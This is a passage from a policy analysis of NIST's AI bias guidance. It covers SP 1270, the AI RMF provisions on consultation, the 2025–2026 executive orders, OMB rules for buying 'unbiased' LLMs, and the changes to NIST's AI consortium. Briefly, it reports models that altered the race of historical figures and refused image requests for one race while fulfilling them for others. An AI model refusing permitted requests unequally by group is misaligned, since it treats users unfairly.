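The final text differed substantially from the draft, and NIST explained why. According to NIST, lead author Schwartz called the new emphasis on social context the main difference and said that comments from "a wide range of people and organizations" had stressed it. The final text also has a new section on discrimination law, which opens with a statement that NIST wrote it in response to public comments. These explanations are better evidence of influence than the matching phrases in the AI RMF drafts, because NIST itself linked the changes to the comments. The legal section covers disability discrimination, which the draft had barely addressed. PEAT's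 comments may have contributed to that, but NIST did not say whose comments prompted the section.

But NIST was expanding an idea already in the draft, which had a paragraph on the need to consider AI within its social system. The final text still calls for techniques that work "across contexts regardless of industry". FedScoop reported that SP 1270 was the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as socio-technical.

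The ACLU's request had a mixed result. NIST kept the sentence the ACLU had criticised, which lists end users, practitioners and professionals, word for word in the final text. Elsewhere, however, it added a strong recommendation that organisations engage the communities a system may affect before deciding to build it. This covers the ACLU's point about early decisions but does not give those communities a share in the decision. The final text had six authors, four from NIST and two from BNH.AI, a law firm specialising in AI. It does not list any of them as a representative of an affected community.

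NIST described SP 1270 as a first step towards more detailed guidance, and its web page on harmful bias still did so when NIST's *AI Research* (2020) was last updated, in February 2025.

### What companies should do under the AI RMF

In its guidance, NIST also tells companies whom to involve in their own work, which is a separate question from who helps NIST write the guidance. A housing charity that comments on a NIST draft influences the guidance, while a tenant whom a software company interviews before it releases a screening tool influences the tool. NIST could consult thousands of people and still write guidance that lets companies consult nobody, or do the reverse.

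NIST's recommendations to companies are mostly in the AI RMF, which lists numbered desired outcomes under its four functions. The eight below deal most directly with bias and involvement. They come from version 1.0, which NIST is revising under instructions that include removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

| Provision | What the organisation should do |
| --- | --- |
| GOVERN 3.1 | Have a "diverse team" inform decisions about AI risk, with a range of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds |
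| GOVERN 5.1 | Have policies for collecting, considering and using feedback from "those external to the team" that developed or deployed the system |
| MAP 1.2 | Draw on people from several disciplines, with "demographic diversity" and knowledge of the field and its users, to establish the context of use, and document their participation |
| MAP 5.2 | Have staff and practices for "regular engagement with relevant AI actors", and for using their feedback about good, bad and unexpected effects |
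| MEASURE 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, in regular assessments, and consult users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary" |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function", and document the results |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Let end users and affected communities "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and build this into how it evaluates the system |
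| MEASURE 4.1 | Fit its methods of measurement to the setting where the system is used, in consultation with "domain experts and other end users" |

Only MEASURE 1.3 and MEASURE 3.3 explicitly mention affected communities. Under GOVERN 5.1, the people "external to the team" could be colleagues from another department. The ACLU's objection also applies to MEASURE 4.1, which refers to end users. A court could consult its judges as the end users without speaking to any defendants.

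The scope of MAP 5.2 depends on what "AI actors" means. In the framework's executive summary, NIST defines them as those who play "an active role in the AI system lifecycle", a definition it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. A defendant given a risk score does not obviously have an active role. Yet in MEASURE 4.3, NIST refers to relevant AI actors "including affected communities". A company could therefore cite NIST's text to justify either including affected people under MAP 5.2 or leaving them out.

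### A speech recogniser with a good average

Suppose 1,000 people call a bank that uses speech recognition on its telephone line. The system fails 4% of the 950 callers who speak fluently (38 people) and 40% of the 50 who stammer (20 people). That is 58 callers, or 5.8%. A manager who had set a maximum failure rate of 6% would approve the system, even though people who stammer are 5% of the callers and about a third of those it fails.

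The average can improve without helping callers who stammer. If engineers halve the failure rate for fluent callers, the overall rate drops to 3.9%. If the 50 callers who stammer stop using the line, it drops to 4% without any change to the software. Schwartz and colleagues describe a similar loop in voice assistants. Non-native English speakers are less likely to use them, so the developer collects less of their speech to train the next version.

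Testing more carefully would help only if the bank knew what to test for. A random sample of 100 callers would include about five who stammer, and the system would fail about two of them, which could easily be due to chance. Breaking the results down by sex, age and race would probably not reveal the problem. To find it, the bank has to recruit enough people who stammer and report their results separately, so somebody has to think of them first.

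MAP 1.2 is the best chance for that to happen before the system is built. A speech therapist among the people describing the bank's callers would probably mention stammering. Under GOVERN 3.1, an employee who stammers could raise it when the team decides which risks matter. But a team can be diverse by every usual measure and still include nobody with this experience. Schwartz and colleagues also caution that using the demographic traits of staff to find problems is not sufficient "and may not be fair"; an employee who stammers may not want to be the bank's expert on stammering.

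Under MEASURE 4.1, callers might explain that the system hangs up during long pauses, so the bank would test it on real telephone calls instead of fluent studio recordings. Under MEASURE 2.11, the bank would then report the 4% and the 40% separately. But MEASURE 2.11 covers only fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function", so if nobody identified stammering as an issue at that stage, the bank could evaluate every bias on its list and still report only 5.8%. MEASURE 1.3 gives the bank another chance to notice the omission, because an assessor who did not build the system, or a charity for people who stammer, might ask for the separate figures.

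After launch, the bank would rely on feedback. Under MEASURE 3.3, a caller whom the system cut off would have a way to report it, preferably one that did not use the same speech recogniser. Under GOVERN 5.1, a charity's complaint would reach someone with a duty to consider it, and under MAP 5.2, bank staff would regularly ask callers about problems. These provisions work only after the system has failed people. They work better here than for many other systems because a caller knows when the telephone line did not understand them, while a rejected job applicant often has no sign that the system failed them, as Color Of Change argued in 2021.

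### What NIST leaves to the company

NIST does not list groups that every organisation must involve. The bank could consult a charity for blind people and a panel of older customers, never consider people who stammer, and still claim to have followed the framework. NIST also sets no test for whether a consultation is adequate. It gives no minimum number of people, does not say whether to pay them, and does not require the bank to explain why it rejected any advice. Because MEASURE 1.3 ties consultation to the organisation's own risk tolerance, a bank with a high tolerance can justify doing less.

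There is also no single measure of fairness, and the choice of measure can change whether a system counts as fair. US hiring guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose the bank applied this rule to successful calls. The system succeeds for 96% of fluent callers and 60% of callers who stammer, a ratio of 63%, so it fails the test. If engineers raised the success rate for callers who stammer to 80%, the ratio would be 83% and the system would pass, but its failure rate for those callers would still be 20%, five times the 4% rate for fluent callers.

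In other cases, two reasonable measures conflict. Suppose a lender scores applicants on their risk of default, and 50 of 100 applicants from the north of a city would default, compared with 20 of 100 from the south. A crude tool gives all northerners a score of 50% and all southerners 20%. These scores are "calibrated", meaning they match how often people with each score default. But a northerner who would repay gets a much higher risk score than a southerner who would repay. The lender could give everyone 35%, which treats reliable borrowers alike, but then the scores would be too low for the north and too high for the south. A better tool would reduce the conflict, but Schwartz and colleagues note that no tool can satisfy both conditions except in special cases, such as when it predicts perfectly or when both groups default equally often.

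This is a good reason for NIST not to prescribe one measure for every system, and a similar argument applies to prescribing whom to consult. NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of every size and sector, and the people worth consulting about a speech recogniser are different from those worth consulting about a tool that reads X-rays. A fixed list would leave out some groups and make firms consult others needlessly. The law also varies between uses. A developer can adjust a speech recogniser using data about its users' demographics, but a lender that adjusts its model by race or sex may face a claim that it treats people differently because of those traits. A small firm facing a long list of consultations might also ignore the guidance altogether.

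These arguments are stronger against fixed lists and formulas than against a test of adequacy. NIST could let the company choose which groups to consult and still ask it to explain why it chose them and what it did with their advice. SP 1270 itself shows why some outside check is needed. Schwartz and colleagues warn there that the people under assessment may have undue influence over an impact assessment, and under the AI RMF, the company that wants to release a system also decides whether it has consulted enough people about it.

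MAP 1.2, MAP 5.2, MEASURE 2.11 and MEASURE 4.1 all call for written records, so an auditor with access to the bank's files could see whom it involved and which groups it tested. But the bank can produce separate results for people who stammer only if it knows which callers stammer, and SP 1270 warns that collecting personal data to monitor bias can raise privacy and legal problems. None of the eight provisions calls for the records to be public, so a customer who wants to know whether the bank tested its telephone line on people who stammer has to ask the bank. The ACLU had asked NIST in 2021 to set standards for audits and impact assessments that covered their public release.

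## What did federal policy change in 2025 and 2026?

Since January 2025, President Trump has changed federal policy on AI bias mostly through executive orders, which are presidential instructions to federal agencies. An executive order can redirect NIST's work, but it can't repeal the 2020 act in which Congress told NIST to support testing for bias. In July 2025 the White House directly instructed NIST on the AI RMF, and NIST is still working on it.

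### January to June 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation is item (ggg) in a long list in section 2 of Executive Order 14148, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces notes to the US Code. The revocation did not withdraw the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had written under Biden's order and published six months earlier.

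Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but defined neither term. He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance".

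This review covered the Generative AI Profile but not NIST's earlier guidance on bias. NIST had published SP 1270 and version 1.0 of the AI RMF before Biden signed his order, so the White House needed a separate instruction to change them. The profile seems to have remained in place after the review, since NIST still listed it on its main page about the framework in mid-2026.

Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The new memo on use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, was issued in April 2025 and kept some civil rights language. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, agencies should maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

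On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested advanced AI systems, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with new tasks. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list of tasks does not include harmful bias.

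In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented CAISI as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That is a reasonable reading for testing of dangerous capabilities. The change probably had little direct effect on the bias guidance, because NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led work on the AI RMF. But CAISI is now "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and Lutnick did not name an equivalent contact for the people on whom companies use it.

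### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after a public call for comments. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), instructs NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides for the agency's outside advisers. Although the actions are called recommendations, NIST treats the revision as an assignment. In a notice on the web version of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency wrote that the plan had "tasked" it with the work.

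The instruction comes in a section on free speech, where the White House argued that federal policy should not interfere with free expression and that AI bought by the government should reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas". This suggests a reason for removing references to misinformation, since a company that tries to limit misinformation may also suppress lawful opinions, and federal guidance might encourage it to do so. Trump gave reasons for opposing diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in a separate order signed the same day. The White House gave no reason in the section for removing references to climate change.

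Elsewhere in the plan, the White House gave NIST work that could include bias. For example, NIST is to publish guidelines to help federal agencies test their AI systems "for compliance with existing law", which includes the civil rights statutes. NIST is also to bring together "a broad range of public, private, and academic stakeholders" on standards for fields such as healthcare and agriculture. "Public" probably means government bodies here, so it is unclear whether NIST would invite a patients' group.

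### Which provisions the instruction reaches

"References to" DEI could mean the words themselves or any passage on a related idea. If NIST deleted only the words, little would change. The executive summary of version 1.0 contains none of the three terms, although NIST wrote there that responsible AI should be "equitable" and that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes. Similarly, environmental harm, which NIST added to its examples in 2022, is a broader idea than climate change.

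The instruction applies most clearly to the heading of GOVERN 3, where NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risk. The table shows how the instruction applies to the eight provisions on bias and involvement.

| Provision | Subject | Does the instruction reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOVERN 3.1 | A diverse team informs decisions | Yes. It comes under the DEI heading and asks for a range of demographics |
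| MAP 1.2 | Who helps establish the context of use | In part. It asks for "demographic diversity", but also for several disciplines |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluating fairness and bias | Possibly, if NIST counts fairness between groups as DEI |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Independent assessors and consultation | No. "Affected communities" can mean anyone the system affects |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Reporting problems and appealing | No, for the same reason |
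| GOVERN 5.1 | Feedback from outside the team | No |
| MAP 5.2 | Regular engagement | No |
| MEASURE 4.1 | Fitting measurement to the setting | No |

The two provisions that explicitly mention affected communities should therefore remain. The instruction mainly threatens NIST's advice about who works on AI risk inside a company.

Even there, NIST could make small edits, such as deleting "demographics" from GOVERN 3.1 and keeping the rest of the list. The bank with the speech recogniser would still have a reason to include a speech therapist or an employee who stammers. But nothing in the provision would prompt the bank to notice that everyone on the team was, for example, under 40.

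MEASURE 2.11 is the hardest case because what happens to it depends on the meaning of DEI, which the Action Plan doesn't define. Trump defined it the same day in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). In AI, he wrote, DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent race or sex, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

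This definition overlaps with NIST's account of bias. Unconscious bias is a form of what NIST calls human bias, and systemic racism is a form of systemic bias. If NIST edited the framework to fit this definition, it could remove much of those two categories, leaving mainly the third, errors in data and calculation. That would make it harder to explain what went wrong with the tool that predicted patients' needs from their past costs, since the cost records could have been accurate.

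NIST has good reasons not to go that far. Trump wrote the definition for an order on federal purchasing, and Congress requires the framework to define fairness and bias. The definition also includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so removing every reference to such discrimination would delete warnings against conduct the administration itself condemns.

NIST could also weaken MEASURE 2.11 without changing its text, because MEASURE 2.11 covers only the issues a company identified in the MAP function. If NIST narrows MAP 1.2, some companies will probably find fewer issues to evaluate.

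It is also unclear whether the instruction covers the Generative AI Profile. The White House named only the AI RMF, but the profile's full title begins with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". This matters to businesses in Texas, whose legal defence depends on the latest version of the profile.

### Where the revision stands in December 2026

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still the current text. In mid-2026 NIST wrote on the framework's main page that "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", but gave no release date and announced no comment period. It had listed the revised framework as future work in its March slides. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* shows that the agency's AI programme page, updated on 30 September, invited comments on a different document, the TEVV-Athlon framework for evaluating AI systems. Some trade websites describe a finished "version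 1.1" of the AI RMF, but NIST's pages list no such version.

NIST has had more than 16 months to remove three subjects from version 1.0, which it wrote in about 18 months. It has not explained why the removal is taking so long. It may be planning a broader rewrite or may have put other assignments first. Meanwhile, it is still building on the existing text. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

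NIST has neither promised to publish a draft for comment nor ruled it out. Its recent practice suggests that it might. During 2026 it asked for comments on several other AI drafts, including one on automated evaluations. It also wrote in version 1.0 of the framework that it would use "AI community experience and feedback" to make improvements.

On the other hand, the White House has already decided which references NIST must remove, and NIST's slides list the revised framework among resources to "advance Administration priorities". Commenters would be unlikely to persuade NIST to keep the GOVERN 3 heading. If the agency makes only the deletions, it may conclude it has nothing to consult the public about. Comments would be more useful on questions the White House left open, such as how to treat MEASURE 2.11 and whether to change the profile.

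### Buying "unbiased" AI

In his order of 23 July 2025, Trump told federal agencies to buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it was developed in line with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give a model.

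Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI works in the private market, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to change it for both.

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. OMB took three weeks longer, issuing its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December. OMB told agencies to put the two principles into all new LLM contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

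At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and a document summarising the model, system or training data. For some uses, the agency can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB suggests tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could ask for a speech praising a Republican senator and then one praising a Democrat, and check whether the model treats the requests alike. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under Trump's order, charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

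OMB made two choices that limit the effect on NIST's work. It dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, which as written now applies equally to any dogma. It also excluded agencies' work on standards and testing methods for general use. NIST therefore doesn't have to design its public guidance on bias around the two principles, but it still has to follow the separate instruction in the Action Plan.

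Some criticism of these rules came from people who share the administration's aims. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street, praised the plan overall but called its provisions on ideological bias "unnecessary regulatory elements". Having the government check models for dogma seems inconsistent with the view that it should leave AI companies alone.

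Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomed the goal of neutral AI but doubted that the government would enforce it. Vendors test their own models, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month federal contract at $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned OMB that Grok had produced claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points. According to Hickok, the administration continued to expand its use of Grok.

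Under OMB's memo, an agency should add the new terms to an existing contract before using an option to extend it. For an 18-month contract signed in September 2025, that might not happen until early 2027. The memo lapses in December 2027.

Hickok also objected that complaints about a model go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. OMB partly dealt with this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for reporting bad outputs, but that process is for "agency users". Suppose an official uses an LLM to summarise benefit applications, and it leaves out a medical condition that would have qualified an applicant. The official can report the error but may never notice it, while the applicant, who has the strongest reason to complain, is not an agency user. The ACLU made the same objection to NIST's draft on bias in 2021.

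### Did the earlier guidance carry a political agenda?

The administration argues that ideology had made AI less accurate, and that the government should not pay for inaccurate systems. In the order, Trump described three models without naming them. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

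The first two examples would also count as bias under NIST's earlier guidance. A model that keeps getting the race of historical figures wrong in the same direction makes the kind of systematic error that SP 1270 starts from, and a model that refuses a request for one race but fulfills it for others treats groups unequally. The administration is therefore pointing to a real problem, much of which can be described with NIST's existing concepts.

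These examples are much weaker evidence against the AI RMF itself, because they are about products and the order does not link any of them to NIST's guidance. None of the eight provisions recommends that a company change how it depicts people or favour a political view. The administration has a stronger argument about the GOVERN 3 heading, because DEI programmes are politically contested and someone who opposes them can fairly ask why a measurement agency told companies to prioritise them.

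The two ideas of bias differ most over intent. The neutrality principle covers judgments that developers "intentionally encode", while NIST stressed that bias often arises unintentionally. In the case of the science careers advertisement that fewer women saw, nobody had built in an ideology, and the advertisement was not false. If an agency had bought an LLM that chose the advertisement's audience in the same way, the model might not have violated either principle. The purchasing rules therefore can't replace NIST's guidance on harmful bias, but the two can coexist. OMB's paired prompts could help test for both kinds of bias. A tester can swap the political parties in a prompt to look for political bias, or the names on two otherwise identical job applications to look for racial bias.

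The main objection to the deletions is that companies will find discrimination harder to measure without the deleted terms. This is plausible, because someone has to decide which groups to compare before comparing their error rates, and references to demographics are a reminder to do so. The references also help an employee asking a manager for money for separate tests to show that federal guidance recommends them.

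But removing a word from voluntary guidance doesn't forbid anyone to test for bias. Discrimination law still applies, and companies can keep using version 1.0. A company could also follow the old wording and still overlook a group. Supporters of the deletions could also argue that companies and agencies that avoid anything labelled DEI would be more willing to use the rest of the framework, including its advice on testing for bias, without the contested heading, which is also plausible. Nobody can check either prediction until NIST publishes the revised text and companies have used it for a while.

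The objection would be much stronger if NIST dropped systemic and human bias from the framework. A company could still calculate differences in error rates, but the guidance would be less useful for explaining them.

### New tasks and a new name in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". Yet some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out. The administration still sees a use for voluntary frameworks, at least on security. The order gave NIST and several other agencies until 1 August to develop one for AI companies to disclose their models. It also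 called for hiring cybersecurity specialists and prosecuting cybercrime.

The same fact sheet mentions a December 2025 executive order against the "inconsistent and costly" effects of differing state AI laws. It could eventually affect state laws that refer to NIST's guidance, such as Texas's, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

The White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced the term "super intelligence" (SI) and applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the legal definition stays the same for now and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace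 the one in the statute.

The order has no obvious effect on how NIST treats bias, since the technology and the legal definition are the same. But a revised framework would presumably have to use "SI" in its name, while state laws and company policies would still cite the "AI" framework.

The public had a limited say in the name. Before signing the order, Trump asked followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% chose "super intelligence". According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation. The voters' choice became federal policy within days, which is more influence than most people who write to NIST can expect, but they could not vote to keep "artificial intelligence". Technology executives had more direct access. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding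 AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order followed a White House summit with them and that they signed a separate accord.

### Can NIST still consult?

To consult well, NIST needs staff to run meetings, read comments and redraft, and outside advisers who will point out what it has missed. Some evidence about both comes from March 2026, when NIST presented its AI work to the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside experts who advise the agency.

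NIST asked the committee how it could "accelerate partnerships and recruitment of talented AI researchers". That suggests it was short of specialists, though most organisations working on AI would like to hire more of them. The slides contain no staff numbers or budget, so they don't show how many people NIST had lost since January 2025 or how many still worked on bias. The 2020 act authorised specific amounts for NIST's AI work only to 2025. Congress can still fund the work without a new authorisation, but the act no longer sets a funding target.

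NIST has a lot of work for the staff it has. The Action Plan alone gives it tasks on data centre security, deepfakes in court, Chinese AI models and productivity in manufacturing. Staff also need time to read public responses. About 400 people and organisations responded to a single request for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That is nearly four times the 106 responses NIST had counted in October 2021 after its first request on the AI RMF.

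NIST can still reach large audiences. More than 1,700 people registered for its March webinar on international AI standards, and over 1,000 for the one in April. NIST says the series informs the public and invites feedback. A webinar is an easy way to explain a decision to many people, but it gives most of them little chance to influence it.

The advisory committees are harder to assess. The Visiting Committee was active in March, and NIST asked it how to engage stakeholders. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president, is still in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a recent copy of the statute. But a committee can remain in the statute without meeting or having any members, so this is weak evidence that it still gives advice.

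The March presentation also gives some idea of NIST's priorities. Its 28 slides covered testing, standards, security and engagement, and none contained the word "bias".

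## Which routes into NIST's AI work are open now, and to whom?

In early December 2026, anyone can comment on two NIST drafts about AI, neither of which is about harmful bias. Organisations can also apply to join NIST's AI consortium, which offers closer contact with NIST staff than commenting does, but since 2025 NIST has changed what it wants from members and what they may say in public. NIST has also invited people to join "communities of interest", groups that follow a piece of guidance while staff write it.

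### The consortium from 2023 to 2026

The consortium began with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the Federal Register of 2 November. NIST wanted partners to help it work out how to measure whether AI systems are "safe and trustworthy". It listed 17 areas of expertise members could offer, including AI fairness, responsible AI and "socio-technical methodologies", the approach it had taken to bias in SP 1270. NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

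NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST said the consortium had more than 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 8 February. NIST's first member list (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with banks, universities and two state governments. It also includes EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation.

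The ACLU and Color Of Change, two of NIST's most demanding commenters, are not on the list, and neither is any organisation whose name identifies it as a disability group. The list doesn't show whether these groups applied, so they may have chosen not to.

Civil society groups had places in the consortium, but some outsiders still found its parent body, the US AI Safety Institute, hard to follow. At a meeting with the Safety Institute in September 2024, academics and civil society leaders asked for a clearer mission and the active involvement of people from many sectors, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's readout, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

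Members met in person for the first time that December, at the University of Maryland. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, published by NIST, reports more than 290 members and lists five areas of work: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of models. Members presented a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they applied the Generative AI Profile. None of the five areas was specifically about bias, although work on generative AI risks could include it, so the consortium was already focused on safety and security before the change of administration. NIST had closed it to new members and expected to reopen applications in 2025.

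In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement. The old version had encouraged research on discriminatory behaviour in AI models, including behaviour related to gender, race, age and economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The new one reportedly removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) calls the changes short-sighted. Citing a report in Wired, it quotes an instruction to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

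These are press accounts of a contract, but NIST's later application page supports their description of what NIST removed. The page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists 11 areas of expertise. NIST has removed seven of the original 17: safety, fairness, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, socio-technical methodologies, and how humans and AI work together. It has added one, security vulnerabilities. The page does not mention ideological bias, so it doesn't show whether that instruction is still in the contract.

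NIST then said little about the consortium for more than a year. It was still turning away new letters of interest when it updated the old FAQ in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since its founding. This slightly overstates the case, because NIST had published an account of the December 2024 meeting. But one news item is very little public information about a group of nearly 300 organisations whose work NIST had promised to do in the open.

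The silence may have had several causes. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 employees, and the parent institute had just lost its director. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to convene the consortium, but in March 2026 NIST (2026) still listed a "re-envisioned" version as future work.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its AI consortium the NIST AI Consortium and reopened applications. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its new aims include promoting the use of American AI technology. Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes.

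The new remit covers several fields in which biased AI can do serious harm. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists healthcare and law enforcement among the focus areas, along with energy, agriculture and cybersecurity. Members could raise bias in any of these. NIST can also set up separate groups for national security research and would choose their members at its sole discretion.

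### What members agree to now

The table compares the terms in the 2023 notice and the early FAQ with those on NIST's application page and in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, posted in July 2026.

| Subject | 2023 notice and early FAQ | Terms in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can join | Organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models | The same, with an explicit ban on individuals |
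| How NIST selects members | First come, first served, from complete letters | The same, after screening under NIST's internal procedures |
| Who can do the work | No rule about naming people | Only people named in the organisation's agreement, even for temporary help |
| Public statements about the consortium | No limit mentioned | One approved statement |
| Opinion articles | Not mentioned | Members send drafts to NIST for clearance |
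| Openness | Work will be "open and transparent" | No such promise, and the complete list of activities goes to members |

Several of these terms predate the current administration. In 2023 NIST was already looking for "relevant technical capabilities" and accepting members on a first-come, first-served basis. It also invited only organisations, so the explicit ban on individuals mostly clarifies the earlier rule. The early FAQ was much shorter, and the original contract may have contained limits that NIST didn't mention there.

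NIST estimates that the application form takes about five minutes. It sets no deadline and expects to review applications about twice a year. Organisations outside the United States can apply. A letter has to describe the organisation's role, its expertise, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. Expertise without a product can be enough, since NIST asks for expertise, products, data "and/or" models. NIST doesn't explain in the FAQ what it screens applicants for.

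The limit on public statements appears to be the biggest change. A member may say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium, describe the purpose in NIST's words, add that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products there, and repost NIST's announcements. NIST tells members to make no other public statements about the consortium and says it will act if they go beyond the approved text.

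NIST has a reasonable motive for some of this, since the approved text prevents a company from using its membership in advertising to suggest that the government has endorsed its product. But NIST could prevent false endorsements with a much narrower rule. The present rule would stop a charity from telling its supporters which task group it had joined or what it had argued for there.

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* that it was "pleased" to have joined the original consortium and described who else was taking part. A similarly harmless announcement would now break the rule.

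NIST says members planning an outside piece such as an op-ed should send in the draft, and that its public affairs office will "review and clear the request", but it doesn't say which subjects this covers. The answer follows two others about publicity for the consortium, so it probably applies only to articles about the consortium, not to everything a member publishes about AI. If so, the ACLU could join and still criticise the AI RMF in a newspaper without asking NIST first, though a cautious lawyer might advise it to ask anyway.

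Members must also name everyone who contributes, including those who help informally and never deal with NIST. New people cannot start until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. These are sensible security measures for work on chemical weapons or confidential data, but they are a poor fit for an organisation that depends on volunteers.

Together, these terms make the consortium hard to observe from outside. NIST gives members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, but the terms bar members from describing the activities. NIST could solve most of this problem by publishing the list.

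### The six task groups

NIST expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, in six task groups:

- The testing group helps write "zero drafts", preliminary standards on how to check that an AI system does what its designers intended and suits its purpose.
- The annotation group develops tools for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST evaluation programme.
- The evaluation methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI, using input from different kinds of organisations.
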